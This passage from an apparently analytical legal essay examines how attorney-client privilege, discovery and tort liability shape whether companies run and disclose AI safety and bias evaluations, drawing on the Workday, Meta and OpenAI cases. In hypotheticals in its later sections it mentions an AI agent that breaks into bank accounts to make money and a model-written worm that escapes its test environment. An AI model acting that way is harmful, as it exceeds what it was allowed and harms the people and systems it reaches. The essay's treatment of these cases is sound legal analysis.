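The plaintiffs replied that data scientists had written the code, that regulations had dictated how to test, and that "parking an attorney on a datafile" didn't make technical work privileged. Beeler agreed that a lawyer's direction wouldn't be enough. But she relied on a 2004 case from Georgia, *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, which held that raw data isn't privileged, while a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. She found that Workday's lawyers had made such choices and held that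 all three kinds of material were privileged.

This reasoning fits the selection of data better than the results. If a test found that older applicants passed 0.6 times as often as younger ones, that number alone would be little evidence of what the lawyers were thinking. The best answer to this objection is that plaintiffs can calculate their own ratio from the raw data, but in the same order Beeler held that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' raw data. Each ruling is defensible, but together they leave the plaintiffs dependent on hundreds of employers for facts that the Court in *Upjohn* assumed they could get.

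The plaintiffs did get some of Workday's own workforce filings, including its EEO-1 reports, which count workers by race, sex and type of job. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler found the filings relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. The EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for a bias test, because they leave out ages and don't show whom the software rejected.

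The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn the privilege ruling. District judges review a magistrate judge's discovery orders only for clear error or a mistake of law, as the same court noted in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* (2025). On June 24, Lin called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned" and let it stand. The decision doesn't bind other judges, who may want stronger evidence that a test was run for legal purposes.

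Federal courts also disagree about evaluations with two purposes. The appeals court for California and other western states asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose, while the one in Washington, DC, has asked only whether it was one of the significant purposes. A developer's pre-release evaluation would probably not meet the first standard, because its main purpose is to find out whether the model is safe to release.

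Favro contrasts Workday's success with the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which the court ordered a party to produce a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. The party said the prompts and outputs reflected requests for legal advice, but the court found that the spreadsheet was a business document and that lawyers had played little real part in it. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant couldn't claim privilege over 31 documents he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* warns that sending such material to a lawyer afterwards doesn't automatically make it privileged. A researcher who asks a public chatbot to summarize a bad test result may therefore create another document that plaintiffs could obtain in discovery.

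A separate rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. If the chatbot company's lawyers ordered a new test after receiving the family's letter in December, they could probably withhold the results. The family could still get the factual parts if it had a substantial need for them and no practical way to get equivalent information. The March report wouldn't be protected, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the researcher wrote it.

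Lawyers can show work product to outside accountants or other specialists working under their direction, but giving the same people a client's confidences can destroy the attorney-client privilege, as Stewart (2021) explains in *How Sausage Is Made*. An exception covers specialists whom a lawyer needs to understand the client's information, but an evaluator that plans to publish its findings would hardly qualify.

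A judge can also set privilege aside if a client used a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, applied this exception to communications in which Meta's lawyers had allegedly advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

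### How a company loses the protection

Workday had publicized its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", and the plaintiffs argued that it couldn't advertise the tests and then hide them. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege. Workday can therefore reassure customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from the plaintiffs.

A company would probably lose the privilege over its tests if it told a jury that they had found no bias. The plaintiffs can't answer that claim without examining the tests, because the result can depend on which ratings count as a recommendation. The company would have an unfair advantage if it could announce a good result and hide that choice.

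A company that deliberately discloses part of its privileged material must also disclose other material on the same subject if fairness requires it. Workday, for example, probably could not show the jury a bias test with favorable results while withholding those with unfavorable results. A company that wants credit for its bias tests under California's hiring rules therefore has to let the plaintiffs see them.

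A company that prepares a test for a regulator can lose privilege over it in two ways. First, the company can't easily claim that the test's purpose was confidential legal advice if it always meant to send the results to somebody else. Beeler noted that Workday hadn't submitted its data to a regulatory body. Houston Harbaugh argues that Workday would probably have lost if it had, citing a 2011 case about material prepared for the tax authorities. Second, a company that gives a privileged document to the government usually can't then withhold it from private plaintiffs. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit refused to recognize an exception for companies that cooperate with investigators.

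Congress lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else. Legislators could do the same for AI evaluations if they wanted regulators to see more of them, but plaintiffs would lose access to some of the most useful tests.

If a vendor's customers ask for its test results and it gives them to hundreds of employers, it can no longer call the results confidential, and a plaintiff could subpoena any one of those employers.

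Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to separate tests done to get legal advice from tests done for compliance. That is sensible legal advice, but it would also let a company test in private first and run the official test only once it expected a good result. Plaintiffs might learn that the private test existed, because a company has to list the documents it withholds, but they usually couldn't ask jurors to hold the secrecy against the company.

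### How the public gets to see a report

Most of what companies produce in discovery never becomes public. The two sides usually agree on a protective order that lets each mark documents as confidential. The family's lawyers and experts could read the chatbot report but not give it to a journalist. If the case settled, they would typically have to return or destroy it, so the company could keep the report from becoming public by offering the family enough money to settle.

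Secrecy becomes harder to justify once someone uses an internal evaluation to argue about who should win the case. In the western federal courts, a party that wants to seal an exhibit used this way needs compelling reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, and avoiding embarrassment isn't enough. Sealing an exhibit in an ordinary discovery dispute requires only good cause. Journalists can also ask the judge to unseal documents.

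Some of Meta's research became public without discovery, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Discovery in the lawsuits that followed gave plaintiffs access to much more. In November 2025, a newly unredacted brief in the federal social media litigation described Project Mercury, a study that Meta had begun in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. According to the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta halted the project and didn't publish the result. One employee allegedly compared this to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

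Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better without it. Participants did know whether they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected the results, but Meta could have run a better study. The study also doesn't appear to have focused on teenagers, so it is weaker evidence about them than the brief's prominence in the news might suggest.

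When the brief came out, the documents it quoted were still sealed, and Meta objected to how many of them the plaintiffs wanted to release. The public therefore saw the quotations the plaintiffs had chosen before it could see the study. A company in this position has to decide whether to release more of its research. Doing so might provide helpful context, but it would also give other plaintiffs new evidence.

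Trials can expose internal evaluations because lawyers normally present evidence in open court. Jurors in the *K.G.M.* case heard about Project MYST, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Meta recommends parental controls, but the survey found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. An expert's testimony in New Mexico's case also made public the failure rates from Meta's red teaming of its chatbots. This is the clearest example so far of a lawsuit exposing a developer's internal evaluation of a generative AI system. The ChatGPT cases against OpenAI haven't reached a trial where the same could happen.

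### Which tests are exposed, and what are they worth as a defense?

The table assumes that other courts follow the Workday ruling, which some may not.

| Evaluation | Can plaintiffs usually get it? | Value as a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test by a safety team | Yes | Helps if the result was good or the company fixed the problem |
| Test that lawyers designed for legal advice | No | None, unless the company gives up the privilege |
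| Test prepared for a regulator or customer | Yes, perhaps under a protective order | Helps more if the company reported bad results promptly |
| Test by an independent evaluator | Yes, from the developer or the evaluator | More persuasive if the evaluator had good access to the model |
| Test that lawyers order after an injury | No, unless an expert relies on it at trial | May help to dispute the cause, but can't show care before release |

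The tests that could best show a company's care before release are thus mostly ones that plaintiffs can also use against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects to pay $10 million if jurors hear about no test, $6 million if they see a good result and $16 million if they see a bad one. A test has a 60% chance of a good result. If plaintiffs can always get the report, the developer's expected payment is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 16, or $10 million, so testing does not lower it. If the developer can withhold a bad result and waive the privilege for a good one, its expected payment falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10, or $7.6 million.

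Privilege makes the test worth $2.4 million in this example only because jurors never see the bad results. The test would be worth less if jurors assumed that a company that presented no tests hadn't run any. In California hiring cases, a lack of testing can count against the company, and a vendor that keeps all its tests privileged may struggle to prove that it ran any. If withholding a bad result raised the expected payment from $10 million to $12 million, the test would be worth $1.6 million.

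These figures leave out the benefit of fixing a flaw before it hurts anyone, and secrecy can reduce that benefit. Workday shared its bias tests only with people who needed them for legal advice, which may have excluded the engineers who could correct a disparity. Lawyers can tell engineers what to change without showing them the results, but engineers who can't see how a system failed a test are less likely to find out why.

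## Does liability discourage companies from looking for harm?

Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot worries that a safety evaluation will end up in court. It could not test how the chatbot answers suicidal users. It could run the test but have researchers tell managers the results by phone, leaving no report for a plaintiff to request. It could put lawyers in charge of the test and claim privilege over it, as Workday did. Or it could write an ordinary report and never publish it.

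If a company doesn't test for harm, even its engineers don't learn what needs fixing. If it tests but doesn't write down the results, the knowledge is lost when the people who remember them leave. If its lawyers keep the results, there is a record, but the engineers may not see it. An unpublished report can still lead to a fix, and plaintiffs can usually get it in discovery, but users and other developers learn nothing from it. Evidence that a company hid its research doesn't show that it avoided doing research, and there is much more evidence of hiding than of avoidance.

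### Wagner's argument about toxic products

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) makes the classic case that tort law rewards ignorance. People who develop cancer or another disease decades after exposure to a chemical need scientific research showing that the chemical can cause such a disease before they can sue. They seldom have the money or time to produce this research, and trade secrecy may prevent them from learning what the product contains. A manufacturer that never tests its product will therefore usually escape liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

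A manufacturer that tests may give plaintiffs the proof they lacked. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge". Some states protect a company whose research was state of the art, but plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that a good testing program fell slightly short of that standard. Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information, but Wagner argues that he wrongly assumed victims could prove their cases without the company's research.

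Some gaps in the evidence are nobody's fault, because researchers can't ethically give people a suspected poison, for example, or be sure that a result in mice applies to humans. But a company could fill other gaps with one or two short laboratory tests. Wagner objects that courts count both kinds of gap against the plaintiff.

Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. The study shows that companies did little testing, but not that liability was the reason. In 1982, testing a chemical for cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000. Customers rarely paid more for a tested product, and competitors could use the results for free. She acknowledges these problems, which would have left many chemicals untested even if nobody could sue.

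The same study found no toxicity information for 25% of drug ingredients and 38% of pesticide ingredients, most of which needed government approval. Drug companies get sued too, so fear of lawsuits evidently doesn't prevent testing when the law requires it.

Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. A family suing over a suicide usually has the chatbot's messages, and outsiders can test a public chatbot themselves, so not studying the harm protects the developer less. Her argument fits hiring software better, because a rejected applicant can't see how the program scored other people. Even the plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case had no data on applicants' ages. The argument may also fit slow effects of chatbots, such as growing emotional dependence, which researchers could measure only by following people for years.

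### Cybersecurity reports that nobody writes

After a cyberattack, companies often have outside lawyers hire and direct the investigators, partly because they hope privilege will protect the findings. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 to study how this practice affects security.

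About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers had become more reluctant to have reports written since 2020, when a court refused to treat a report on a data breach at Capital One as privileged.

Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One described the danger of a report that recommends nine improvements when the client makes only three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack. Investigators replied that a client can't remember a spoken list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that technical staff find it harder to get money for repairs without a report to show their managers. Reports were more likely when the client had good security, so the worst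 failures were the least documented.

Security tests done before an attack are a closer parallel to safety evaluations, and courts seldom let companies withhold the results. When the health insurer Premera claimed privilege over its 2013 and 2014 security audits, a court ruled that they were a normal part of its business. Some lawyers therefore tone down such assessments, and one told the testers to leave a damning report in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought the risk of lawsuits deterring these tests was more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack is worth much more to a company than avoiding an awkward document.

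The study is good evidence that fear of litigation affects what companies write down, and it gives some reason to doubt that this fear stops them from testing. It can't show how common either response is, because the researchers chose people with relevant expertise rather than a random sample. They also didn't interview in-house lawyers, who might know of tests that their company decided against. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports related findings, but apparently from the same 69 interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

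The reassuring finding about security tests before an attack may not apply to every AI product. A company that skips a security test risks its own systems and data. The vendor of a biased hiring tool loses much less, because the tool harms people applying for jobs at other companies.

### What Meta's researchers alleged

In September 2025, a Senate subcommittee heard allegations that Meta's lawyers had restricted research into whether its products were safe. The most detailed public account is *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), by a researcher who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He told the senators that the company tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, and that researchers on sensitive subjects had to clear their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer.

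In one of Sattizahn's studies of virtual reality, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Women were about twice as likely as men to say the harm had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn alleges that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from the research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. If this is true, it is close to deciding not to test after an earlier test had found a problem.

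He also alleges that Meta demanded that he erase evidence that people in virtual reality had demanded sex acts and nude photos from children in Germany. He further alleges that Meta had outside contractors store reports of harm so it could claim not to know about them. That may not work in court, since a company has to produce documents it has a legal right to get from others.

Another researcher, Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, said Meta had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. In later written answers, Sattizahn (2025) said six current and former researchers had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

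Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Lever also said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since early 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) rejected this description and called Meta's response untruthful.

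The 180 studies show that Meta hadn't banned such research, but not whether lawyers had removed the most important questions from them. The rejected proposals would be more informative. Eight days after the allegations became public, a group of senators asked Meta for those proposals and the reasons each was rejected.

The senators' letter, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), also suggests that tort liability wasn't the only motive. According to the whistleblowers, Meta's legal staff cited concerns about regulation and the company's reputation, including a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform. The federal law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service when it actually knows that a user is under 13. Like some tort rules, a regulation written this way gives companies a reason not to find out. Sattizahn blamed commercial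 pressure for a separate decision to let children and adults on different devices play together in a virtual reality app without any safety research.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers advised researchers in order to limit the company's potential liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Her ruling is stronger evidence of the lawyers' motive than a former employee's recollection, but the District of Columbia had to show only probable cause that Meta had used the advice to hide wrongdoing.

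A federal judge in California was more cautious, deciding in January 2026 that privilege still protected certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) argues that Williams's approach would expose routine advice about reducing litigation risk. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to step in, holding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). Meta could still win the point in an ordinary appeal, where the standard is easier to meet.

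### Evidence from AI developers

There is little direct evidence that AI developers have avoided safety evaluations for fear of liability. Workday put its bias tests under lawyers' control, but it did run them. In their letter, the senators asked Meta for its research on how generative AI harms children, but neither the letter nor Sattizahn's statement describes a chatbot test that lawyers blocked.

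Some evidence suggests that companies keep looking for harm even when they face liability. By June 2025, Meta had faced years of litigation over Instagram, yet it tested a chatbot product and recorded failure rates above 50%. OpenAI published several poor scores after the Raines sued it. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, but the state hasn't proved this in court, and suppressing a warning is different from refusing to test.

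A lack of documented cases would be weak evidence that companies rarely avoid looking for harm, because decisions not to run a test leave few records. An executive can reject a proposed test in a meeting, and a researcher who expects a refusal may never propose one. Confidential interviews with developers' safety staff and lawyers, like those that Schwarcz and colleagues conducted, could reveal some of these decisions.

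### Why ignorance is also risky

A company can't rely on ignorance as a defense. A court can treat a manufacturer as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, as in the *Borel* asbestos case. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can count as actual knowledge if a company believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Dropping survey questions because the answers would be risky could fit that description.

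Juries can punish a failure to test, too. Wagner reports that a federal appeals court upheld $6.5 million in punitive damages against the breast implant maker Dow Corning, on top of $840,000 in compensation. The company had rushed its implants to market and tested them inadequately. It had also ignored evidence of harm, so the case doesn't show what a company with no such evidence would have paid.

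A careful analysis may not help a company much in court either. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors were no more lenient toward a carmaker that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. If real jurors react the same way, companies face a penalty for knowing about a risk even when they handle that knowledge responsibly.

Strict penalties for destroying evidence could encourage companies to give results by phone, because the penalties don't apply to a report that nobody wrote.

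The commercial need to know what a model does probably influences AI developers more than any of these rules. A developer can't sell a coding agent to a bank without finding out how often it deletes the wrong files. A developer also can't easily stay ignorant of a product's harms when millions of people use it, since users post its worst answers and nonprofits test it. These pressures are weaker for a private screening tool.

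Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can help an operator. This is plausible for a company that found a problem and fixed it, but less reassuring for one that can fix only part of the problem, as is usually the case with language models. They also report that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so even very high stakes don't guarantee that people will look for harm.

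### Keeping test results out of court

The most direct way to keep liability from discouraging companies from testing for harm is to stop plaintiffs from using the results. American law already does this for some lenders. Since 1996, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination has been able to withhold the results from regulators and borrowers if it corrects any likely violation it finds. It loses this privilege if it uses the results in its own defense.

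The privilege covers only tests that produce new information. A lender that sends its model invented applications, identical except for details that suggest the applicant's race, would probably qualify. A lender that calculates approval rates from its existing loan files would not, though this is often the more useful test for a lending model. Borrowers can still find out that a test took place and what method the lender used, and their experts can analyze the loan files. They therefore lose less than the Workday plaintiffs did.

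The 1996 law's privilege serves the public better than attorney-client privilege because it requires lenders to correct violations, while attorney-client privilege protects a bad result even if the company does nothing about it. For the same reason, a lender may prefer to have its lawyers run the test. It is unclear how much extra testing the law has produced, partly because the results stay secret when a lender successfully claims the privilege. If legislators extended the law's privilege to hiring tools, they would probably also have to narrow attorney-client privilege for bias tests, or vendors would have little reason to accept the duty to fix what they find.

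A 2005 law created a privilege designed to encourage hospitals to share analyses of medical errors. Hospitals can send the analyses to patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain them. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent later harm. These are the hospitals' own opinions, but they suggest that legal protection can get people to share bad news.

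An injured patient can still get the original medical records, and loses only the hospital's analysis of what went wrong. A similar rule for AI evaluations would deprive people suing a developer of more. A family can see its own conversations with a chatbot, but no single user's records would show that a safeguard misses, say, 30% of suicidal messages. The developer's evaluation may be the only source of that number.

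Schwarcz and colleagues propose letting companies keep their investigations of cyberattacks confidential without routing them through lawyers, but requiring them to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. An AI version could protect engineers' discussions of how to fix a model while requiring the developer to release the model's failure rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim, which would make it expensive for a company to investigate without writing up its findings. It also proposes a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting AI incidents, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

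In federal court, a plaintiff also generally can't use a company's later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was careless. Without this rule, a company might delay a fix for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. A plaintiff can still use the improvement for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that no safer design was feasible.

The rule usually doesn't stop jurors from hearing about the test that led to the repair. In 1986, for example, a federal appeals court let jurors hear about a stress test that a helicopter maker had run after a crash. The rule also doesn't apply everywhere. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version doesn't cover strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and invite many more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence for one. The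 Raines sued in California, so if the court treats ChatGPT as a product, their lawyers may be able to tell the jury about the changes OpenAI made after Adam's death. The 1974 court's reasoning seems sound for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it was a prediction about how companies would behave, not a finding.

### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers can make it harder for a company to stay ignorant of harm, if the company lets them test its models. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose access or face a lawsuit. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

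The law already offers researchers some protection. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, DC, held that researchers wouldn't commit a crime under the federal hacking law by using fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination, even if the sites' terms forbade it. Two years later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither prevents a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract.

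Injured people lose almost nothing when researchers get this protection, and they may gain a great deal, because a developer that receives a researcher's report can no longer say it didn't know about the problem. In cybersecurity, many companies already promise not to sue researchers who report flaws, and some pay for the reports. But these promises help only where outsiders can reach the system. Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot, but vendors of hiring software usually sell only to employers, and outside researchers can't test a model that its developer uses only internally.

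### Protection in exchange for certification

Some proposals would reward testing by limiting the liability of developers that agree to it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers of the most advanced AI. A developer that joined voluntarily and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. The protection wouldn't cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, so it wouldn't help a vendor accused of discrimination. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

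In misuse cases, a certified developer would have less to fear from its own bad test results, since victims couldn't use them to win damages. But the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack would have to sue whoever misused the model, and that person may be untraceable or have no money. The developer would also have less reason to run any test that its certifier didn't require, so the quality of testing would depend heavily on the certifier.

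The offer is attractive only if developers expect to lose misuse cases. If certification requires $3 million of extra testing, a developer that expects to pay $5 million in damages for misuse will join, but one that expects to pay $1 million won't. If states follow the White House's advice not to hold developers liable for other people's crimes, developers will get the protection that Ball wants them to earn, even if they aren't certified.

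California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, similarly proposed legal protection in exchange for certification. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical documents. A company could meet that condition by honestly reporting that it did very little testing, so a bill of this kind rewards disclosure more than evaluation.

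The closest precedent is a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling certified antiterrorism products and services. Many companies have obtained the protection, but courts have rarely had to apply it. After a gunman attacked a Las Vegas music festival in 2017, the site's owner, MGM, argued that the law barred the victims' claims because a certified company had provided security. MGM then settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on that argument. The case provides little evidence of whether certification made anyone safer, but it shows that a safe harbor may not spare a company an expensive dispute.

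### Making a missing test costly

Courts or legislators could penalize companies that don't test instead of protecting those that do. Wagner proposes that if a manufacturer hasn't done minimal testing, the court should presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness. The plaintiff would still have to prove exposure and a serious harm that the product could plausibly have caused. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption, for example by testing the product after the suit began.

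Courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although the law required one. Nobody could say how they had died, but California's Supreme Court still ruled for the family. Wagner suggests that the hotel's flagrant violation explains the ruling, since a lifeguard would have seen what happened.

The presumption could make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. Suppose 1,000 people who used an untested chemical develop a disease, and the chemical caused 100 of the cases. The manufacturer may pay nobody under the present rules, but could owe damages to all 1,000 under Wagner's. She would allow companies five to ten years to prepare and suggests that damages may need a cap. This risk would be smaller for a chatbot, because a developer that had kept the old model could test it and try to rebut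 the presumption, which would also give developers a good reason to keep old models.

Wagner would pair this penalty with immunity for a manufacturer that runs a comprehensive set of tests and finds its product safe. The immunity is harder to adapt to AI, because scientists can list the main laboratory tests for a chemical, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can cause harm. Anthropic's evaluations failed to reveal how dangerous Hacker-Opus was, and a rule that treated such evaluations as conclusive would have left any victims without compensation.

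*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should make companies investigate the widespread harms they have chosen not to study. It builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's proposal for a "knowledge remedy", under which a company can be required to produce research as well as pay damages.

Lawsuits can produce research into harm. In a settlement with people whose drinking water contained C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, DuPont agreed to an independent scientific panel. About 69,000 people provided health information, and by 2012 the panel had found probable links between C8 and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that C8 could cause any disease the panel linked to it, and in 2017 it and a former subsidiary settled about 3,500 injury claims for $671 million. The lawsuit produced the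 research the victims needed, but only after years of exposure. An AI settlement could fund a similar study of companion chatbots, which might be much faster if the developer provided its usage data.

The simplest solution is to require companies by law to test before release. Companies then can't avoid a bad result by choosing not to test, and they will struggle to claim that a required test was confidential legal advice. The high rate of testing for drugs suggests that such requirements can work when a regulator also has to approve the product. But legislators would have to specify the tests and revise them as models change.

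A duty to report bad results without a duty to look for them could make matters worse, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of disclosure suggests. Wagner (2004) argues that existing statutes don't require companies to assess the harm they may be doing, and impose more regulation on those that do. Since 1976, for example, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence of substantial risks. In 1991 the agency offered to cap the fines of companies that handed over reports they should already have submitted, and it received more than 10,000 reports. The companies had done that research despite the risk of lawsuits.

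## Can liability and insurance reach harms too large for a developer to pay?

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If testing and fixing the model would halve the risk, the work would be worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to the developer. If the work cost $300 million, the developer would refuse to do it.

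Liability also depends on somebody being able to sue, which won't be possible if a disaster stops the courts from working. Rare disasters also leave no record of past claims. A car insurer can study millions of crashes, but there has never been a trillion-dollar AI accident, so developers, insurers and juries have to rely on safety evaluations and expert judgment.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. They were then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion, but investors might pull out after a disaster, just when the company needed money. Both have grown enormously since, but a $1 trillion judgment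 would still bankrupt either of them.

### Why negligence may work better near bankruptcy

Strict liability usually gives a company a better reason to test than negligence does, but this can change when the company can't pay for the harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three safety programs for a product that could do $200 billion of harm. The table gives the average costs, assuming that a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care under negligence.

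| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to society, including harm | Cost to developer under strict liability | Cost to developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

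Society would do best with the comprehensive program. The developer picks the basic program under strict liability, because a safer product saves it too little money. Under negligence, it picks the advanced program, which frees it from liability altogether.

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but this follows from the numbers only for the advanced program. The developer never expects to lose more than $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to avoid liability. If the court required the comprehensive program, the developer would return to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. A court may therefore get such a company to do more testing by requiring less than the ideal amount.

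Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing might save the company. OpenAI has already used this kind of defense in its answer to the Raines' suit, where it argued that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for users' mental health.

### What American law already covers

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) explain in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organization RAND, that ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers, so victims of an AI catastrophe could sue without a new law. Because courts take industry custom into account, the primer suggests that companies and researchers publicize new safety methods and get industry bodies to adopt them. Courts may then expect every developer to use those methods.

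The primer also describes much uncertainty, since a disaster that crosses state lines could lead to suits under many different rules. Liability does little to influence a developer that dismisses a serious risk because of its unusual views.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer may be liable for careless containment. The Hugging Face breach, two years after the paper, was a similar accident on a much smaller scale.

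### Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident related to a risk too large to insure. Developers would then pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens.

For example, suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money, and the agent breaks into bank accounts and steals $5 million. If the jury decides that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, it would add $100 million to the damages. If there were 10,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, the extra payments would total $1 trillion, and developers would start paying while they still had money.

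*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's article, acknowledges that courts would have to change the law considerably. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that didn't happen, so legislation is a more likely route. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation.

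*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that courts would estimate the link between small accidents and catastrophes inconsistently, and that developers might get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety work. The damages depend heavily on that estimate. If the jury in the example had chosen 1 in a million, the extra damages would have been $1 million, and past cases would have given the jury little guidance.

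A developer's evaluations would probably be the best available evidence. The developer could use them to show that the theft came from an isolated fault, and the plaintiffs could use them to show that the model often evades restrictions. The proposal would therefore increase both the reward for a good result and the penalty for a bad one.

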